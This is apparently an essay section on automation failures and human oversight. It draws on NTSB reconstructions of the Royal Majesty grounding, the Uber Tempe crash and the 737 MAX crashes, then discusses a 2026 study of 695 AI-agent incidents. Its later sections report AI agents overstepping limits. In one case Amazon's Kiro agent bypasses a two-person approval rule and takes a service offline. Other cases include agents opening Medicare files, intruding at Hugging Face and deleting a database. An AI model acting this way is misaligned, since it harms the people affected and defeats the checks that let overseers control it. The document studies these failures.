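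METR thinks AI probably sped up developers by late 2025, but it considers the size of the effect unclear because of which developers took part in its study and which tasks they submitted. If the developers who gain most from AI don't take part, or withhold the tasks on which it helps most, the study will underestimate the benefit. METR is changing the study's design for this reason.

Meanwhile, developers' own estimates have grown. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group surveyed, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. If so, what people have heard about AI affects how much they think it helps them. The survey didn't measure how long anyone's work took, so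 it can't show whether the gap has closed.

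## Accident investigations and incident records

An employer's records seldom show when an unnoticed error began, but accident investigators can often work it out from data recorders, logs and testimony. They can then establish how long people took to understand that a machine had gone wrong, and what those people could have seen in the meantime. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has published such reconstructions for a cruise ship, whose officers took about 33 hours to understand the failure, and a test car, whose operator had less than six seconds to do so. It has also examined two airliner crashes in which the pilots knew early that something was wrong but struggled to work out what to do.

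### A ship 17 miles off course

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. An autopilot steered it along a planned route using positions from a GPS receiver. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the receiver's antenna cable came loose within an hour or so. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and compass heading. This method can't correct for wind and current, so the ship drifted west while its instruments showed it on course.

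The receiver gave some signs of this. It chirped for one second, displayed "SOL" and "DR" for the rest of the voyage, and marked its data as invalid. But a simple fault, a loose cable, became a systemic failure because the receiver's small screen was in the chart room behind the main console, nobody had connected the receiver to a louder alarm, and the autopilot's makers had not programmed the autopilot to read the invalid mark.

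| Time | What happened | How the officers responded |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, 12:52 to 13:11 | The receiver lost the satellites, briefly recovered, then lost them for good | Nobody noticed the letters on its screen |
| 10 June, 18:45 | A buoy appeared on the radar where the chief officer expected the one at the entrance to the shipping lane | He assumed it was that buoy, but it was probably another one about 15 miles away |
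| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights that ships in the lane can't normally see | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing |
| 21:45 | The master asked about the next buoy, which had not appeared | The second officer said he had seen it |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer again did nothing |
| 22:20 | The ship suddenly veered | The master ran to the bridge and saw Nantucket Island on the radar |
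| 22:25 | The ship ran aground | The master found that the GPS position was wrong by at least 15 miles |

Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million.

The officers checked the ship's position by plotting it on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the figures from the GPS receiver, so the chart always agreed with the screen. The autopilot's own check failed for a similar reason. It compared the GPS position with its own dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and compass data, the two positions were almost identical. Neither check could reveal the error, just as programmers could not find a silent defect by rerunning the supplied example.

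Earlier failures had also given the officers a reason to rely on the alarm. When satellite signals were poor on previous voyages, the map on the radar screen had jumped about and the alarm had usually sounded. On this voyage, the map stayed steady and the alarm did not sound.

The officers could have found the error by using the ship's Loran-C receiver, which calculated the ship's position from radio stations on land. The chief officer testified that he compared the positions from the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them only about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the drift, because if the ship drifted at a steady rate, it was already about 14 miles off course by 17:00. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

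The second officer heard the lookouts' reports but did not understand what they meant, a failure at the second level of situation awareness. He told the master that he had seen the missing buoy, and later explained that he had said this because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The NTSB attributed the grounding partly to his inaction and the officers' overreliance on the automation, and partly to poor training and the design of the bridge equipment.

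### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at 45 mph, with one operator in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the next few seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

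About 6 seconds before the impact, the operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent and that braking could no longer prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when doing so would only make a collision less severe, so it now depended on the operator to act.

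The operator looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her. According to a secondary account, *Blind Spot*, the system alerted the operator only about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The operator couldn't see how the software had classified the woman, but if she had been watching the road, she could have seen the woman and realised that the car wasn't braking for her. By the time she looked up, she could do almost nothing. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and a rough calculation supports this. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard (at 7 metres per second squared) needs about 59 metres to stop from 45 mph, a distance the car would cover in about 3 seconds.

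The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Moray and Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from a missed signal, but the investigators had better evidence here. The camera showed her looking away from the road for extended periods throughout the trip, so she was monitoring less than the job required, whatever the right amount was.

Uber had also removed several protections. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while other companies such as GM's Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). Volvo had built the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber turned these off whenever its own system was driving. Uber also rarely reviewed its recordings to see whether operators were watching the road.

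The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also thought that removing the second operator had made the remaining operator's task harder and taken away a safeguard. That is plausible, but we can't tell from one crash whether a second person would have prevented it, and in Skitka's experiment a second crew member made no significant difference. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator. It also began monitoring operators' attention as they drove, which addresses the problem more directly.

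### Boeing's assumption of immediate action

The 737 MAX pilots had many signs that something was wrong. A faulty sensor made the aircraft's MCAS software push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail. Pilots could counter each movement with switches on the control wheel, or stop them altogether with two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor.

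The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares the two flights that crashed with an earlier flight on which a different crew dealt with the same fault. It relies on preliminary accident reports.

| Flight | Difference between the two sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | About 20° | Countered several movements, then used the cutout switches | Landed |
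| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements, but not the last few fully | All 189 people aboard died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Countered two movements at least partly, then apparently used the cutout switches | All 157 people aboard died |

On all three flights, the control column began to shake around take-off to warn of a stall, and the captain's speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. On Lion Air 610, the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed, apparently to find out which instruments were right.

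Boeing had assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser by seeing a wheel in the cockpit turn, noticing the aircraft change course, or feeling the controls get heavier. It also assumed that they would take "immediate action" to relieve the heavier controls, that this would take no exceptional skill or strength, and that they would follow the procedure they had memorised. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed these assumptions. The standard was therefore immediate action, with no set number of seconds.

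Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls get heavier and saw the nose drop, but they did not also have to deal with a shaking column or conflicting speed and altitude readings. The test therefore showed how well pilots handled one effect of a faulty sensor by itself, but not whether they could pick it out from the others.

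Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond helped determine how much protection the design needed. Boeing classified the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", partly because it expected pilots to respond in time. The NTSB found that none of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and these crews' experience, the Flight Safety Foundation reported.

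The captain on the earlier Lion Air flight used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. This unplanned test showed that the problem depended on the motor, and he didn't have to work out what every alarm meant.

The Ethiopian crash shows that finding the right remedy may not be enough. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had told pilots to set the stabiliser switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the stabiliser was still holding the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls. The data suggest that the stabiliser motor was reconnected about 32 seconds before the crash. The pilots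 made two brief corrections, and five seconds later the automatic system pushed the nose down again.

### Records of 695 AI-agent incidents

Official investigations of AI agents are still rare, so researchers rely mostly on public reports. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used two databases of AI incidents with 3,754 records in total. They selected records that involved any of 98 agent products, had an "agentic" tag, or had "agent" or "bot" in the title, which gave them 950 incidents after removing duplicates. They read the news reports behind each one and excluded 255 that did not involve an agent, had caused no actual failure or harm, or did not arise from an interaction with people, leaving 695.

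The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had not selected and found that 23 met their criteria. At that rate, they missed about 228 incidents, or about a quarter of those that qualified. None of the 23 needed a new category, which is some evidence that the categories cover what the databases contain.

The researchers assigned each incident one or more of 12 failure modes. They also divided the incidents by autonomy. In low-autonomy cases, a person took part in each step, as in a conversation with a chatbot. In high-autonomy cases, the agent took the lead while a person delegated, approved or observed.

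| Failure mode | What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People didn't know they were dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | People couldn't tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | People couldn't tell what the agent was doing, had done or planned to do | 19 | 19 |
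| Insufficient control | People couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | The agent went beyond what the user had asked | 170 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | People could see the failure but had no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | People tried to stop the agent or take over, but couldn't | 25 | 17 |
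| No effective repair | People couldn't undo or correct the harm | 22 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioral drift | The agent gradually moved away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission for one purpose spread to others | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People came to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they once managed | 49 | 5 |

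The study counts chatbots, voice assistants and a car's driver-assistance system as agents, so many of these incidents did not involve an AI teammate.

Failures went undetected in 152 incidents, or 22% of the total. This happened in 38 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (16%), compared with 25% of the 453 low-autonomy incidents.

When an autonomous agent deletes a company's database, the failure is obvious, but often too late for anyone to stop it. Of the 60 cases with no time to intervene, 54 involved high autonomy. Noticing these failures therefore doesn't mean that people supervise autonomous agents better. A chatbot's false reference can go unnoticed for much longer. In one low-autonomy case, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to an Australian government department that contained invented research and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside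 the firm found the errors after the report came out.

One of the high-autonomy cases involved Lovable, whose agent builds applications for its users. The agent wrote a login check with reversed logic, which blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. Trying to open a protected page with and without permission could have exposed the error, but nothing in the building or publishing process caught it, and more than 170 applications went out with the flaw. One of them exposed 18,697 user records. An incident count can include this as a single event, even though the same error was in all of those applications.

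Wang and colleagues argue that what people can see, stop and undo depends on an agent's setup as well as its underlying model. In one of their supporting cases, from December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A more capable model might have chosen a safer repair, but the missing approval would still have been a weakness.

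### How hindsight makes failures look obvious

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once you know an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. Anyone who reads the *Royal Majesty* timeline knows the ship will run aground, so every strange light looks like a warning. The second officer didn't know this, and his map showed the ship where it should have been.

Suppose a ship's GPS position is badly wrong on one voyage in 1,000. Suppose also that an officer fails to find an expected buoy on 2% of voyages when the position is right, perhaps because of glare or a weak radar echo, and on 90% when it is wrong. After one missing buoy, the chance that the ship is off course is only about 4%. If the officer also sees unexpected red lights, and they are equally strong evidence and independent of the missing buoy, the chance rises to about 67%.

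With these numbers, the officer could reasonably have believed after the first sign that the ship was probably on course. He still should have checked, because comparing the two receivers would have taken little time and even a 4% chance of running aground is far too high for a ship with 1,509 people aboard. Hindsight can make his belief look more foolish than it was, but failing to check was a mistake even given what he knew at the time.

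Less than two hours before a cruise ship ran aground, a fishing boat radioed it, identifying it by a position about 17 miles from where its second officer thought he was. In hindsight, the call looks like the best warning anyone gave. But it was not urgent, it came amid a conversation in Portuguese, and the officer had no reason to think it was for him. The NTSB could not establish whether he was listening, and considered it reasonable that he did not respond.

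Hindsight can also make a remedy look more certain than it is. The crew had left the ship's depth alarm set to zero, so it never sounded. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. Investigators can be fairly sure that the alarm would have sounded in shallow water, but less sure how he would have responded, since he had not acted on several reports from his lookouts.

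### Missing cases and the missing denominator

The earlier Lion Air flight is useful evidence because its crew faced the same fault and landed. But the public might never have heard of it if the same aircraft hadn't crashed on its next flight. Investigators usually study accidents, so they see far fewer cases in which people noticed a failure in time. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had also dealt successfully with earlier GPS failures, which came to light only because investigators asked about them after the grounding.

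Incident databases depend even more on publicity, because someone has to notice a failure, connect it to an AI system and make it public. Two OpenAI cases from 2026 show how late this can happen. In June an OpenAI agent opened Australian Medicare files, but the company didn't learn of it until August. OpenAI traced a July intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. An intrusion that the victim never notices or decides not to disclose may not appear in any public record.

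The databases also miss many incidents that do become public. When Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title, they found 20 in one database and 16 in the other, with only six in both. The method for estimating errors from two independent reviewers gives a total of about 53 (20 × 16 / 6), and the databases together contained 30. The true total could be higher if both databases rely on the same news stories, or lower if they gave some of the same incidents different titles.

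Publicity also affects which failures enter incident records. Reporters are more likely to write about an agent that deletes 15 years of family photographs than about one that puts a slightly wrong total in a spreadsheet, though the spreadsheet error may be much more common and much harder to notice.

Even a complete list of failures would not give a detection rate, because that also requires the number of errors that people caught. The study excluded cases that caused no actual failure or harm, so it would leave out most errors that a reviewer caught in time. The 152 undetected failures could be half of all errors or one in 1,000. The other 543 incidents can't supply the missing number, because they are other kinds of failures, not successful checks.

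The same problem affects comparisons between levels of autonomy. The study has three times as many undetected failures at low autonomy as at high autonomy. But if people used low-autonomy systems 100 times as often as high-autonomy ones, undetected failures would be about 33 times as common per use at high autonomy. Wang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from the sizes of their counts.

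These records are still good evidence of how people miss failures. A few well-documented cases can also disprove a claim that something never happens. Three flights were enough to show that pilots do not always respond to unwanted stabiliser movement as Boeing had assumed. Finding out how often they respond correctly would require testing many crews with the same faulty sensor and all the alarms it triggers.
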